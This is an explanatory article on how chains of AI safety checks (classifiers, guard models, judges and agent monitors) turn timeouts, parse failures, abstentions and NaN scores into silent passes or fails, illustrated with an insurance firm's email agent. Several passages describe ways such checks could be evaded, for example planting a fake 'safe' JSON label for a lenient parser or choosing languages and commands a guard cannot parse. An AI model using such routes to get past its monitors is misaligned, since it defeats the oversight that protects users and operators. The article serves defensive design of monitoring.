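# How unknown verdicts pass through chains of AI safety checks

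## What a chain of safety checks is and how a check ends without an answer

Companies that run AI systems usually use other programs to catch harmful requests, answers and actions. Some are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Others apply simple rules, such as a list of forbidden addresses. Still others are monitors, which follow what an AI system does over time and can raise an alarm or stop it. Monitors matter most for AI agents, in which a language model runs commands, edits files or sends messages on someone's behalf, often with nobody watching.

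A *check* is any component that judges a request, an output or an action, and a *chain* is a set of checks whose results jointly decide whether something may proceed. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions these checks cover, describes some of the toolkits for building chains. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails checks a model's inputs and outputs and what the system executes. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), a check that the agent still pursues its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. Designers often put the checks that need the least computation first. The guard in *ElephantBroker* (2026), software for running agents, has six layers, with fixed rules near the start and a language model at the end for cases that are still ambiguous. Developers typically monitor an advanced AI agent by having another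 review its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release.

A check's *verdict* is the result it returns. A *pass* means the check found the thing acceptable, and a *fail* means it found the thing unacceptable. *Unknown* means the check applied but established neither. A check that crashes returns nothing, which also counts as unknown because it gives the rest of the chain equally little information.

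When the chain finally has to act on a request, an unknown often becomes a pass or a fail. This is a *collapse*, and it is *silent* if no record of the unknown remains. A chain *fails open* if it lets the request proceed when a check gives no answer, and *fails closed* if it stops the request. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open among them. Its entry, *CWE-636*, defines failing open as a design that, after an error, falls back to a less secure state than other available options. According to the entry, the usual motive is to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and saves the owner administration and support costs.

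### An agent that wants to send an email

An insurance firm uses an AI agent for its correspondence. An employee asks the agent to send a customer's claim file to a repair garage. The agent opens the file, writes a short email, attaches the file and calls the firm's mail tool. Before the mail tool runs, the email has to get through four checks.

- **A** is a model-based classifier. A language model reads the employee's request and answers the question "is this request harmful?"
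- **B** is a rule for outside recipients. It looks the recipient's address up in a blocklist, a table of addresses to which nobody at the firm may write.
- **C** is a router. It estimates the risk of the message and sends high-risk messages to a deep check, which is slow and thorough, and the rest to a quick one, which only searches the text and attachments for things like card numbers. Both answer the question "is this message safe to send?"
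- **D** is a monitor. It reads the log of the agent's actions and tests it against one rule: once the agent has opened a customer file, it must record the access before the session ends.

The checks differ in *polarity*, which is whether the question used is "is this safe?" or "is this harmful?" A "yes" is a fail from A but a pass from the deep check behind C. Polarity makes little difference as long as every check returns an answer.

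### How a check ends in unknown

Check A runs on a server outside the firm. It normally answers within half a second, and the firm's code waits up to two seconds before moving on. When the server is overloaded or down, the time runs out and the verdict is unknown. Usually the delay has nothing to do with the email, so the unknown doesn't indicate whether the request is harmful. It might if someone has found a kind of request that reliably slows the classifier.

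B can't reach a verdict without an address to look up. It has none if the agent addresses the email to "garage-partners", a distribution list whose members the mail server fills in only on sending. Missing information does not always produce an unknown. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes monitors for the order and timing of agent actions. In it, an agent that responds to computer incidents needs a valid approval before it may take a destructive step, and the monitor blocks the step if the approval is missing or out of date. The monitor can decide because its rule requires an approval, whereas B's rule requires the address not to appear on the list it checks, which B can't determine without the address.

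A model can also answer on time and still leave the chain without a verdict. If A returns a paragraph that weighs both sides, the code that looks for "yes" or "no" may find neither, which is a *parse failure*. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared *FinVerify*, a system that verifies the figures financial agents report, with a language-model judge. They allowed the judge one retry after an unreadable answer and counted a second failure as an abstention.

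*Abstention* in the strict sense is deliberate: the check has run, but its confidence is too low for a verdict. C might estimate the email's risk at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 without classifying it as high or low. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, implements this. A rule engine gives every proposed tool call a risk score. Calls below a low threshold go ahead, calls at or above a high one stop, and those in between go to a judge model, which answers SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. UNCERTAIN leads to a third, deeper analysis.

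The evidence from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) is against treating an abstention as a mild fail by default. The study ran a lightweight monitor that withheld an agent's answer when the traces of its tool use looked wrong. On three openly available models, the monitor abstained on 13 to 55% of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it abstained on 186 tasks, and a control run without the monitor got 100 of those wrong. Abstaining at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. This is one monitor with one set of signals, and a better one may well do better, so the link between abstentions and risk needs to be measured for each check.

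The deep check behind C can run into a different limit, which is time. Suppose it passes the firm's sharing rules and the permissions on the claim file to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Some problems are too hard to solve in the time available, and the solver then returns "unknown", one of its three standard answers. A solver-based check can also end without an answer because it lacks information. FinVerify uses the solver Z3 to test whether the filed figures, the prescribed formula and the reported value can all hold at once. If they can't, the claim is in violation. If the formula is incomplete or unavailable, the check abstains.

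D returns unknown even when nothing has malfunctioned. When the agent calls the mail tool, it has opened the claim file but has not yet recorded the access, and the rule gives it until the end of the session to do so. The log therefore shows neither compliance nor a violation. A faster server or better model would not change that, because the deciding event has not happened yet. Unknown is the normal state for this sort of monitor in the middle of a session. A firm that made D fail closed would block every email the agent tries to send between opening a file and recording the access.

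### Unknown and not applicable

B covers only emails to outside recipients. If the email goes to a colleague, B gives no verdict, and this should not count as a gap. The result is *not applicable*, meaning that the conditions under which the check gives a verdict were not met.

Security auditing has long distinguished between the two. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a format for automated tests of computer settings in its *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*. In this format, the test of a single rule has nine possible results, six of which have a clear counterpart in check B.

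| NIST result | When a tool reports it | Counterpart in check B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | The target met all conditions of the rule | The address is not on the blocklist | pass |
| fail | The target did not meet all of them | The address is on the blocklist | fail |
| error | The engine could not finish, for example for lack of access rights | B has no permission to read the blocklist | unknown |
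| unknown | The tool could not interpret the engine's output | The database returns a code that B cannot interpret | unknown |
| notchecked | The engine never evaluated the rule, for example because it does not support it | A new mail tool does not call B at all | unknown |
| notapplicable | The rule does not concern this target | The recipient is a colleague | none: not applicable |

A chain may drop a result of "not applicable" and go on, but dropping an unknown amounts to a pass. FinVerify follows this rule. It uses fixed conditions to decide which tests a financial claim needs and removes the others from the plan. If a remaining test lacks evidence, it returns an abstention, which a pass on another test cannot override. Guan and colleagues also have FinVerify abstain when no test applies. A naive program would accept the claim in that case, because the statement "every applicable check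 passed" is true when there are no checks to contradict it.

The boundary is less firm than the table suggests, because a chain must also determine whether a check applies, and it can get that wrong. When the recipient is "garage-partners", B can't determine whether the address is on the blocklist, and it may not be able to determine whether the recipient is an outsider either. If the code treats "not known to be an outsider" as "colleague", the chain reports the unknown as "not applicable". FinVerify seems to be open to a similar error. Its test for information from the future applies when the software has resolved a cutoff date for the question. If the question states a date but the software misses it, FinVerify would leave the test out of the plan, when an abstention might be preferable.

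Designers also exempt some cases from a check on purpose. The safety router in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) applies rules to each tool call and then checks it with a small language model, but it skips the model for tools on a known-safe list, such as web search, to avoid false alarms. Calling the model check "not applicable" for these tools is reasonable as long as the list is right. However, a search query can still send private text to an outside server, and only the rules check such a query.

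### A pass without the evidence for it

All the unknowns so far leave some trace, such as a timeout, an empty field or an odd answer. The hardest case leaves no trace because the check returns "pass". Suppose an update to the firm's mail software moves attachments into a new data field. The quick check behind C still searches the old field, finds no card numbers because the field is empty, and passes the email. The result should be "unknown", since the check never saw the claim file, but no later step can tell this from the verdict.

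Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, documented 18 failures of this kind in 11 groups of AI software projects. Liao started from public repairs, placed a recognisable marker where the repaired code had changed, and ran the versions before and after the repair. In a typical pattern, a guard inspects the field called "messages" while the request carries its content in another called "input". The application works normally, but the guard receives empty or outdated content. A case in NeMo Guardrails went wrong one step later. A text-pattern detector correctly flagged forbidden text, but the framework had no instruction to block the output based on that result, so the fail verdict was lost and the output went through. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault reached a point where the software enforces a decision, such as blocking or routing. The count doesn't measure how common the problem is,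 because Liao selected reproducible cases and excluded versions that crashed loudly or failed closed.

A language model that judges from a transcript alone may lack the decisive fact, such as whether a file really changed. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), its verdict then rests on its prior assumptions. Such a verdict looks like any other. Judge models may also be getting less material to assess. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

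One remedy is to require more evidence for a pass. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from agents that work in a user's files, a run counts as unsafe if any predefined signal appears. If none appears, a second test checks whether the available records are good enough to support a verdict of safe. If they aren't, the run is "Inconclusive". *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applies the same standard to 49 unflagged agent runs and does not accept them as evidence of compliance. FinVerify also requires stronger evidence for a failure. Only a deterministic test may establish a violation, so when a test that relies on a learned model reports a failure, the system records an abstention.

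### Two branches for three verdicts

The mail tool either runs or it doesn't. Somewhere before it, the firm's code has to turn verdicts into that choice, and the usual instrument is an `if` with an `else`. A programmer can write it in two ways:

```
# version 1
if verdict == "fail":
    block(email)
else:
    send(email)

# version 2
if verdict == "pass":
    send(email)
else:
    block(email)
```

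Both versions do the same thing with a pass or a fail, so any test that uses only those two verdicts will succeed on both. If the verdict is unknown, version 1 sends the email and version 2 blocks it. This happens even if neither programmer thought about timeouts, because the `else` branch handles every verdict that the `if` condition doesn't match.

The choice can be even less visible when it depends on the check's polarity, meaning whether it tests for harm or for safety. In Python, a function that ends without returning anything yields `None`, which an `if` treats as false. Suppose each check's code catches its own errors and then returns nothing. After a timeout, "if harmful, block" lets the email through, while "if safe, send" holds it back.

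Security specialists know these slips as ordinary programming faults. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which follows a widely used ranking of web security risks, groups failing open with unchecked return values, uncaught errors and conditional code without a default case.

A third verdict postpones the choice but doesn't remove it. After an UNCERTAIN verdict, SafeHarness uses its judge model to classify the tool call as coming from either the user's legitimate intent or an injected instruction, which is again a choice between two answers. Holding the email for a person to review keeps it from being sent in the meantime.

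*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes two guards that handle an unanswered check in opposite ways, and it states both choices openly. One guard checks the commands an agent wants to run, partly by comparing their options with those in each program's help text. The software could not extract any options from the help text of about one program in eleven. For those programs, the guard abstains on that part of the check and admits the command, so an invented option goes through. The other guard applies an agent's edits to program code and refuses an edit when the place for it is ambiguous. It put a change in the wrong place once in 8,320 trials, but it also refused some valid edits. The study assumes that agents make mistakes but do not try to deceive the guard. An agent or attacker trying to get past the guard would have reason to seek out programs without readable help text.

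## Reading a verdict out of a model's text or score

The `if` statements above act on a verdict, which check A must first get by asking a language model whether the employee's request is harmful. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The firm's code stops the reply at a maximum length, searches it for an answer and converts the answer into a pass or a fail. Some models return a number instead, which the code compares with a threshold. Each of these steps can turn an unknown into a pass or a fail, and some can reverse a clear verdict from the model.

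Much of the evidence comes from *judges*, language models that grade other models' output in experiments. Judges return verdicts in much the same formats as *guards*, which are models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Judges' failure rates suggest how guards may fail, but they aren't measurements of guards.

### Reading the right token

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so a program can compare the probabilities of the two possible answers without waiting for a written reply. *DARWIN* (2026), a study that develops jailbreaks and a guard against each other, reads Google's ShieldGemma this way and counts a prompt as unsafe if "Yes" is more probable than "No".

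Such a comparison almost always favors one answer, even if both are very improbable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Unread or Unenforced?*, which tested two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on harmful prompts in various encodings. One guard puts two line breaks before its verdict. The code at first read the position of the first line break, where "safe" and "unsafe" both had almost no probability, and it reported that the guard blocked nothing when it actually blocked almost everything. Spaces cause a similar problem, because "unsafe" with a space in front of it is a different token from "unsafe" without one.

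Since then, Zhang and colleagues have reported the combined probability of the two labels for every run. A sum close to one means the code is reading the verdict from the right place, and they treat anything else as a format failure. A deployed guard could apply this test to each request. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.0003 and "safe" has 0.0004, the verdict should be unknown, but a guard that only compares the two returns a pass.

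### Replies that end before the verdict

Models that reason in writing often put the verdict last. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one such guard. Mozilla.ai's software for running it prompts the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. If such a reply reaches the length limit, the verdict is cut off.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often that can happen. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, ten times and in both orders, and had to name the better answer as A, B or tie. The code found no verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies and in almost none of Claude's. Gemini's unreadable replies had hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, though an explanation of this kind normally takes a few hundred. Ayyagari attributes their length to a repetition loop, caused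 by setting the reasoning allowance to the minimum of 128 tokens. The 24% is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini behaves under normal settings, but it shows that a setting unrelated to the question can make a quarter of a check's verdicts unknown.

Structured output removed nearly all of these failures. The provider's software restricts the model to text that fits a given format, here an explanation followed by a field that can only contain A, B or tie. In the full study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge and benchmark. It isn't clear why this worked so well. A loop inside the explanation would still fill the reply up to the limit, so the restriction seems to prevent such loops from starting. Ayyagari also set the software to abort the study if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run were unreadable. Operators could take the same precaution.

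The option doesn't always work, so the code still has to check what it receives. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted the option for JSON, a common format for structured data, but then returned ordinary prose without any error message.

Another solution is to put the verdict first. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks a model's answer as the model writes it, gives its label before the evidence, so the program can act before the explanation is complete. If the guard's reply runs too long and is cut off, only part of the explanation is lost. The drawback is that the guard must choose a label before writing out any reasoning.

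When Mozilla.ai's software finds no verdict, it fails closed by setting the field `valid` to false, as it would for a violation. It also adds a flag called `parse_failure` in a separate field. Programs that read the flag can distinguish an unreadable reply from a violation, but a program that reads only `valid` counts both as violations.

### What the parser accepts

The code that extracts the verdict, the *parser*, can also misread a complete and correct reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied whether small models abandon correct trivia answers when a user objects. A judge labelled the answers CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first run, the parser counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones, and no incorrect or unclear ones. It searched for CORRECT first, so it counted INCORRECT labels as correct because the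 word INCORRECT contains CORRECT.

The error caused no crashes or unreadable replies. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed it because a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to get every trivia question right. That was impossible for a model of that size, and they had read transcripts in which it was wrong. They changed the parser to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first.

The usual labels of safety checks make the same error easy. "Unsafe" contains "safe", so a search for "safe" turns every fail into a pass. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) has a judge answer "harmful" or "not_harmful", and a search for "harmful" would match both, turning every pass into a fail. This second error is easier to discover, because users complain when a check blocks everything.

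A strict parser avoids such confusions but rejects replies that a person could easily read. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark on the review of formalised mathematics, accepts a direct reply only if the whole text is "aligned" or "misaligned", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the parser accepted only a bare JSON object. All 612 requests finished normally, but it rejected 211 of the replies because the judge had wrapped the object in the marks that Markdown, a simple text format, uses for program code. The number of rejections depended heavily on how the prompt phrased the judging criterion. With a neutral wording, 188 of 306 replies were invalid, compared with 23 of 306 with a strict wording. If check A had a parser like this and failed closed, a small edit to its prompt could stop most of the firm's email.

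*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a more lenient parser. It strips the Markdown marks, takes the first text that looks like a JSON object, corrects common variants of the field names and, as a last resort, searches for the labels. Anything still unreadable counts as a failure of the tested model, but none of the 72,620 judged outputs ended up unreadable. That is a good result for the format, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts are right, because the parser that confused CORRECT and INCORRECT also reported no unreadable replies.

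An attacker can also exploit a lenient parser. Suppose the employee's request to the agent contains a small JSON object with the label "safe", and A quotes it in its explanation before giving its own verdict. A parser that takes the first object then reads the quotation as the verdict. It seems safest to strip decoration that can't change the meaning, such as the Markdown marks, and then require an exact label in a known place.

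Some replies contain no verdict because the model declined to judge. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much verdicts depend on the phrasing of the prompt, separates refusals from malformed replies. Its software has to recognise each model family's refusals, because it would otherwise count them as disagreement between two verdicts. Treating a refusal as another label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. The distinction also matters in a safety check, where a model may refuse to assess a request because it is so clearly harmful. The unknown verdict is then a warning, which a timeout usually isn't.

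The language of the text can also affect how often a judge's reply can be parsed. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had eight judges assess code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese, with four styles of prompt. Most combinations produced few parse failures, but gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts, and Qwen3-VL-235B, which was almost faultless in most settings, had a high failure rate in Greek when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The causes were malformed JSON, endless repetition and refusals that broke the format. Someone trying to get past a check that fails open could look for the language in which its replies are most often unreadable.

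With the same style of prompt, Qwen3-VL-235B also returned valid but empty JSON in more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. The judge was supposed to list the errors in a comment, so code that only counts entries will find none and treat the comment as good. A guard that lists the rules a text violates could pass harmful text in the same way. To prevent this, the parser has to treat a missing or blank field as unknown, and the format needs an explicit entry for "no violations".

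### Counting unreadable replies

A researcher measuring the quality of a check can delete unreadable replies, but a working chain can't. Deleting them is harmless only if they resemble the rest, and often they don't. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), a model translates plain-language instructions into commands for industrial controllers. Five replies were unreadable, and all five concerned instructions with out-of-range values, which a safety check should stop. The study keeps them in the total and reports that the model issued a command in 123 of 132 cases, or 93%. Deleting them would have given 123 of 127, or 97%.

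A better method is to report bounds. Suppose a guard judges *N* requests, calls *k* of them harmful and gives *m* unreadable replies. Counting every unreadable reply as "harmless" and then every one as "harmful" gives the two ends of an interval:

```
lowest possible share:   k / N
share after deletion:    k / (N - m)
highest possible share:  (k + m) / N
```

The share after deletion always lies within the interval, but the share alone isn't enough to determine the interval's width. The width is *m*/*N*, the rate of parse failures.

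Weng and colleagues used this method on judges of agent behaviour. They rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, had three annotators confirm this for every rewrite, and counted how often the new wording flipped a judge's verdict on the same agent run. A judge's verdict can also change when the identical prompt is repeated, so they subtracted the rate of such changes, which they call *jitter*. Three of the four main judges always returned a readable verdict, but Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did not, even with up to two retries.

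Gemini received 300 agent runs. For 55 of them, too many of its replies to the original policy were unreadable to calculate the jitter. The remaining 245 runs each had three equivalent rewrites of the policy, making 735 comparisons. In 153 of these, the reply to the rewritten policy was malformed, leaving 582 complete comparisons. The published rates imply about 51 flips among those 582, and the jitter was 1.1%.

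| Treatment of the 153 malformed replies | Flips | Flip rate minus jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as no flip | about 51 of 735 | about 6% |
| Delete them | about 51 of 582 | 7.6% |
| Count each as a flip | about 204 of 735 | 26.6% |

Weng and colleagues report the interval as 7.6% to 26.6%. Their lower end comes from deletion, so the full interval starts at about 6%. That interval still covers only the 245 runs that remained. If the 165 comparisons from the other 55 runs are counted as non-flips for the lower end and as flips for the upper end, the interval widens to roughly 5% to 40%.

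The upper end matters in practice if a chain fails closed, because a change from "pass" to an unreadable reply then stops the email just as a change from "pass" to "fail" would. It is not an estimate, since it is unlikely that every malformed reply hides a flip.

The interval also affects how the judges rank. The study combines its measurements into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.47, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28, and Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41. Gemini ranks below Claude throughout this range, but its rank relative to DeepSeek depends on how one counts the malformed replies. A passage in the appendix puts Gemini last across the whole range, which is inconsistent with the paper's numbers.

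Differences between two rates need more care than single rates. Zhang tested how much 12 wordings of a judge's prompt change the share of a model's responses that the judge calls harmful. The main analysis excludes the 4.6% of judgments that were unreadable. As a check, Zhang also counted them all as harmless, and then all as harmful. The gap between the highest and lowest share, averaged over six models, was 11.5 percentage points when unreadable judgments were excluded, 11.5 when they counted as harmless and 13.7 when they counted as harmful. Zhang concludes that the main results hold, but the gap for GPT-4.1 rose from 2.1 to 5.5 points. The check also gives GLM-5 a gap of 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 in the main analysis, so the two may rest on different data.

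The largest possible gap between two prompts comes from counting the failures as harmful under one and harmless under the other, so counting them all the same way doesn't show the full range. If 5% of replies are unreadable under each prompt, the true gap could be up to five points larger or smaller than the gap with all failures counted as harmless.

Excluding replies that have no valid score can be defensible. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant cues, such as a claim about who wrote an answer, shift the scores that seven judges give on a scale from 1 to 10. The parser found no valid score in 0.9 to 2.6% of replies, for example because the judge wrote "7–8" or used words instead of a number. The mix of failures was almost the same with and without the cues, with each kind differing by no more than one percentage point. They also calculated that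 their main result would move by less than 0.02 points if every truncated reply had been as biased as possible. Truncation affected at most 0.8% of replies, so a worst case for all the failures would be somewhat larger. The argument for exclusion is still sound, because failures were rare and similar in the conditions being compared, and a pessimistic calculation did not change the conclusion.

The case for exclusion is much weaker in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). In its test with WebShop, a simulated online store, 192 of 500 agent runs ended because the software couldn't parse the agent's output. The paper argues that these failures are probably linked to hard tasks and to eventual failure, so it does not treat them like runs that merely hit the step limit. It excludes them from its main figures, which describe only the 308 runs without a parse failure.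 Its qualitative conclusion is the same in an alternative calculation that includes them.

Some measures leave out failures by default. LeanReviewBench excludes them from precision and recall but keeps them in the total for accuracy. A guard's recall is the share of harmful items it catches. If a guard catches 50 of 100 harmful requests and returns gibberish for the other 50, its recall is 100% when the gibberish doesn't count. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate.

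### Scores and thresholds

A numerical score can also be unknown, even though there is no text to interpret. IEEE 754, the standard that most computers follow for calculations with fractional numbers, includes a value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations without a meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero.

A guard's score can easily become NaN. The score is often the probability of "unsafe" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". If the code reads the wrong token position and both probabilities round to zero, it divides zero by zero. Plain Python stops with an error, but the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch return NaN and continue.

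Under IEEE 754 every ordered comparison with NaN is false. NaN is not greater than 0.8, and it is not less than or equal to 0.8 either. The following two versions of a threshold therefore differ, although they look equivalent:

```
# version 1
if score > 0.8:
    block(email)
else:
    send(email)

# version 2
if score <= 0.8:
    send(email)
else:
    block(email)
```

The two versions do the same thing for every ordinary number, but for NaN, version 1 sends the email and version 2 blocks it. Simplifying `not (score <= 0.8)` to `score > 0.8` therefore changes a check that fails closed into one that fails open. Similarly, in SQL databases, the same unknown excludes a row from a search but lets it past a rule on what the table may contain.

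Comparisons treat a missing score differently from NaN. Mozilla.ai's software for gpt-oss-safeguard always leaves its score field empty, because the model gives only a verdict. In Python, comparing an empty value (`None`) with a number raises an error. JavaScript treats its equivalent, `null`, as zero when comparing it with a number, so both versions would send the email. JavaScript also replaces NaN with `null` when it writes data as JSON. A NaN that version 2 would have stopped can therefore reach another JavaScript program as `null` and be treated as zero, the score of a completely harmless message.

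The remedy is to validate the score before comparing it with anything. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a system that accepts a judge's confident verdicts and sends the other cases to a second judge, treats a reply as invalid if a field is missing, if the label isn't on the list, if a probability is NaN or infinite, or if the probabilities' sum differs from one by more than 0.025. It also rejects a reply whose verdict isn't the label with the highest probability, a test that can catch a misread label. The system never repairs an invalid reply or asks the same judge again. It escalates every invalid reply from the first judge to the second, and counts an invalid reply from the second as an error. It records network failures separately, so that an overloaded server doesn't count against a judge's reasoning.

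A valid score can indicate doubt that the verdict leaves out. With a threshold of 0.8, a check passes a score of 0.79 just as it passes a score of 0.02, unless its designers reserve a band of scores for abstention.

### Guards with a middle label

Some guards have a separate label for doubtful cases. SentGuard can answer "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". It reads incomplete answers, so further text may well settle an "uncertain". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models use "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", where "controversial" means that the content's harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's rules. A "controversial" label differs from a parse failure because the guard has assessed the text, and a better reply from it wouldn't help. The firm using the guard still has to decide whether it allows such content.

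A program with only two outcomes has to treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as either safe or unsafe. The model's developers distinguish a strict reading, which counts it as unsafe, from a loose one, which counts it as safe. The strict reading catches at least as many harmful texts as the loose one, but it also blocks at least as many harmless ones. Which reading scores better overall depends on the test.

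In an invented example, a guard labels 80 of 100 harmful texts unsafe, 12 controversial and 8 safe. Of 100 harmless texts, it labels 4 unsafe, 10 controversial and 86 safe. The last column gives F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of blocked texts that are harmful).

| Reading of "controversial" | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: unsafe | 92% | 14% | 89% |
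| Loose: safe | 80% | 4% | 87% |
| Deleted from the test | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Deletion gives the best F1 because it removes the difficult texts, but a guard in use could not achieve that score because it has to deal with every text. The order of the other two depends on how people labelled the test. If they had classed 8 of the 12 controversial harmful texts as harmless, the loose reading would score higher, by 91% to 85%.

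Published comparisons therefore need to state which reading they use. *DARWIN* evaluates six guards as two-way classifiers. For Qwen3Guard, it looks for "Safe" or "Unsafe" in the reply and has no entry for "Controversial". A program that follows this rule applies the loose reading if its `else` branch passes and the strict reading if it blocks, so the same replies can produce different scores.

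## Combining pass, fail and unknown: truth tables, order and votes

The insurance firm's email must pass four checks, so the firm's code has to combine four verdicts into one. If every verdict is a pass or a fail, ordinary logic is enough. The email may be sent if A and B and C and D all pass. The meaning of "and" is less obvious when a verdict is unknown. Logicians have defined it in several ways, and a program can implement any of them without its programmer having chosen one.

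### Strong Kleene logic

*Strong Kleene logic* suits most safety checks. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced it in 1938 for computations that might never finish. AND combines checks that must all pass, and OR combines checks when one pass is enough. The order of the two verdicts makes no difference.

| One verdict | Other verdict | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | pass |
| pass | unknown | unknown | pass |
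| pass | fail | fail | pass |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | fail | fail | unknown |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

NOT swaps pass and fail and leaves unknown unchanged. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré give the same tables as arithmetic in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Valued Logic*. If fail is 0, unknown is ½ and pass is 1, then AND takes the smaller value, OR takes the larger, and NOT *x* is 1 − *x*. A chain in which every check must pass therefore gets the lowest verdict among its checks.

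A single rule produces every line of the tables. If every way of replacing the unknowns with passes and fails gives the same result, that is the result. Otherwise, the result is unknown. *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to electronic circuits, where the third value can stand for a voltage that is neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1. In the firm's chain, if A times out and B finds the recipient on the blocklist, the email fails whatever A would have returned, so the firm can block it without waiting. If A times out and B passes the email, the result depends on A and is unknown.

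NOT is needed because A tests whether the request is harmful, while the chain tests whether it is acceptable. If A times out, "harmful" is unknown, so "not harmful" is unknown too.

In *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) use these tables to compare data-sharing policies written in ODRL, a web standard for stating who may use data and for what. In their example, the Bavarian State Library opens its German-language manuscripts to users in Europe for non-commercial purposes, and a French archive asks for access from France, in French, for scientific research. The place is compatible with the policy. The purpose is unknown, because the vocabulary used does not specify whether scientific research is commercial. The language is in conflict, so the whole request is in conflict whether or not the research counts as commercial.

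### Waiting for every check or stopping early

In *weak Kleene logic*, also called Bochvar's logic, one unknown makes the whole result unknown, so a fail combined with an unknown gives unknown instead of fail. *Multiple-valued Logics* explains how Kleene related both versions to computation. The weak tables describe a computation that has no result unless all its parts finish, while the strong tables allow a result even if some parts never finish.

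A programmer can implement the weak version by accident. Python's `asyncio.gather` runs several checks at once and returns a list of their results. By default, if one check raises an error, the caller receives the error instead of the list. When A's server is down, the caller therefore doesn't receive B's fail, and if the code responds to errors by sending the email, the firm writes to an address on its own blocklist. The option `return_exceptions=True` puts the error in the list of results, so the code can apply the strong tables.

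When checks break down separately, the weak tables throw away good information, and Mustafa and colleagues rejected them as too conservative. The weak tables can be defended when the third value means "meaningless", as Bochvar read it. For example, if the mail software garbled the message before any check saw it, B's fail may concern an address that nobody typed. But then B's verdict should also be unknown, and the two logics agree when every verdict is unknown.

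Many programming languages follow a third logic. They evaluate "and" from left to right and stop as soon as they can. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described the matching three-valued tables in 1961, and *An experiment with denotational semantics* (2019) reproduces them. If the first check ends in an error, evaluation stops there and the second check never runs. The order of the checks now affects the result:

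| First check | Second check | Strong Kleene AND | Weak Kleene AND | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | unknown | fail | unknown | fail |
| unknown | fail | fail | unknown | unknown |

The last two columns differ in whether evaluation can stop early. Bergstra and Ponse (2023), in *Conditional logic as a short-circuit logic*, show that evaluating both sides from left to right without stopping early gives Bochvar's logic again.

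With left-to-right evaluation, the checks that rarely end in unknown should come first. The common practice of putting rules that need little compute before models that need more has roughly this effect, since a blocklist lookup times out less often than a model on a remote server. This ordering doesn't help when the rule is the check that lacks information, as B does with the "garage-partners" list.

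Python's `or` has a further trap. Suppose each check returns `True` for harmful, `False` for harmless and `None` after a timeout, and the code combines them like this:

```
harmful = check_a() or check_b()
```

If A times out and B finds nothing, Python treats A's `None` as false, moves on to B and returns B's `False`. The combined verdict is "harmless" and doesn't record the timeout. If the programmer had written B first, the result would have been `None`. With a plain `if harmful` check, the email is sent either way, but a log of the combined verdict would show a missing result when B comes first.

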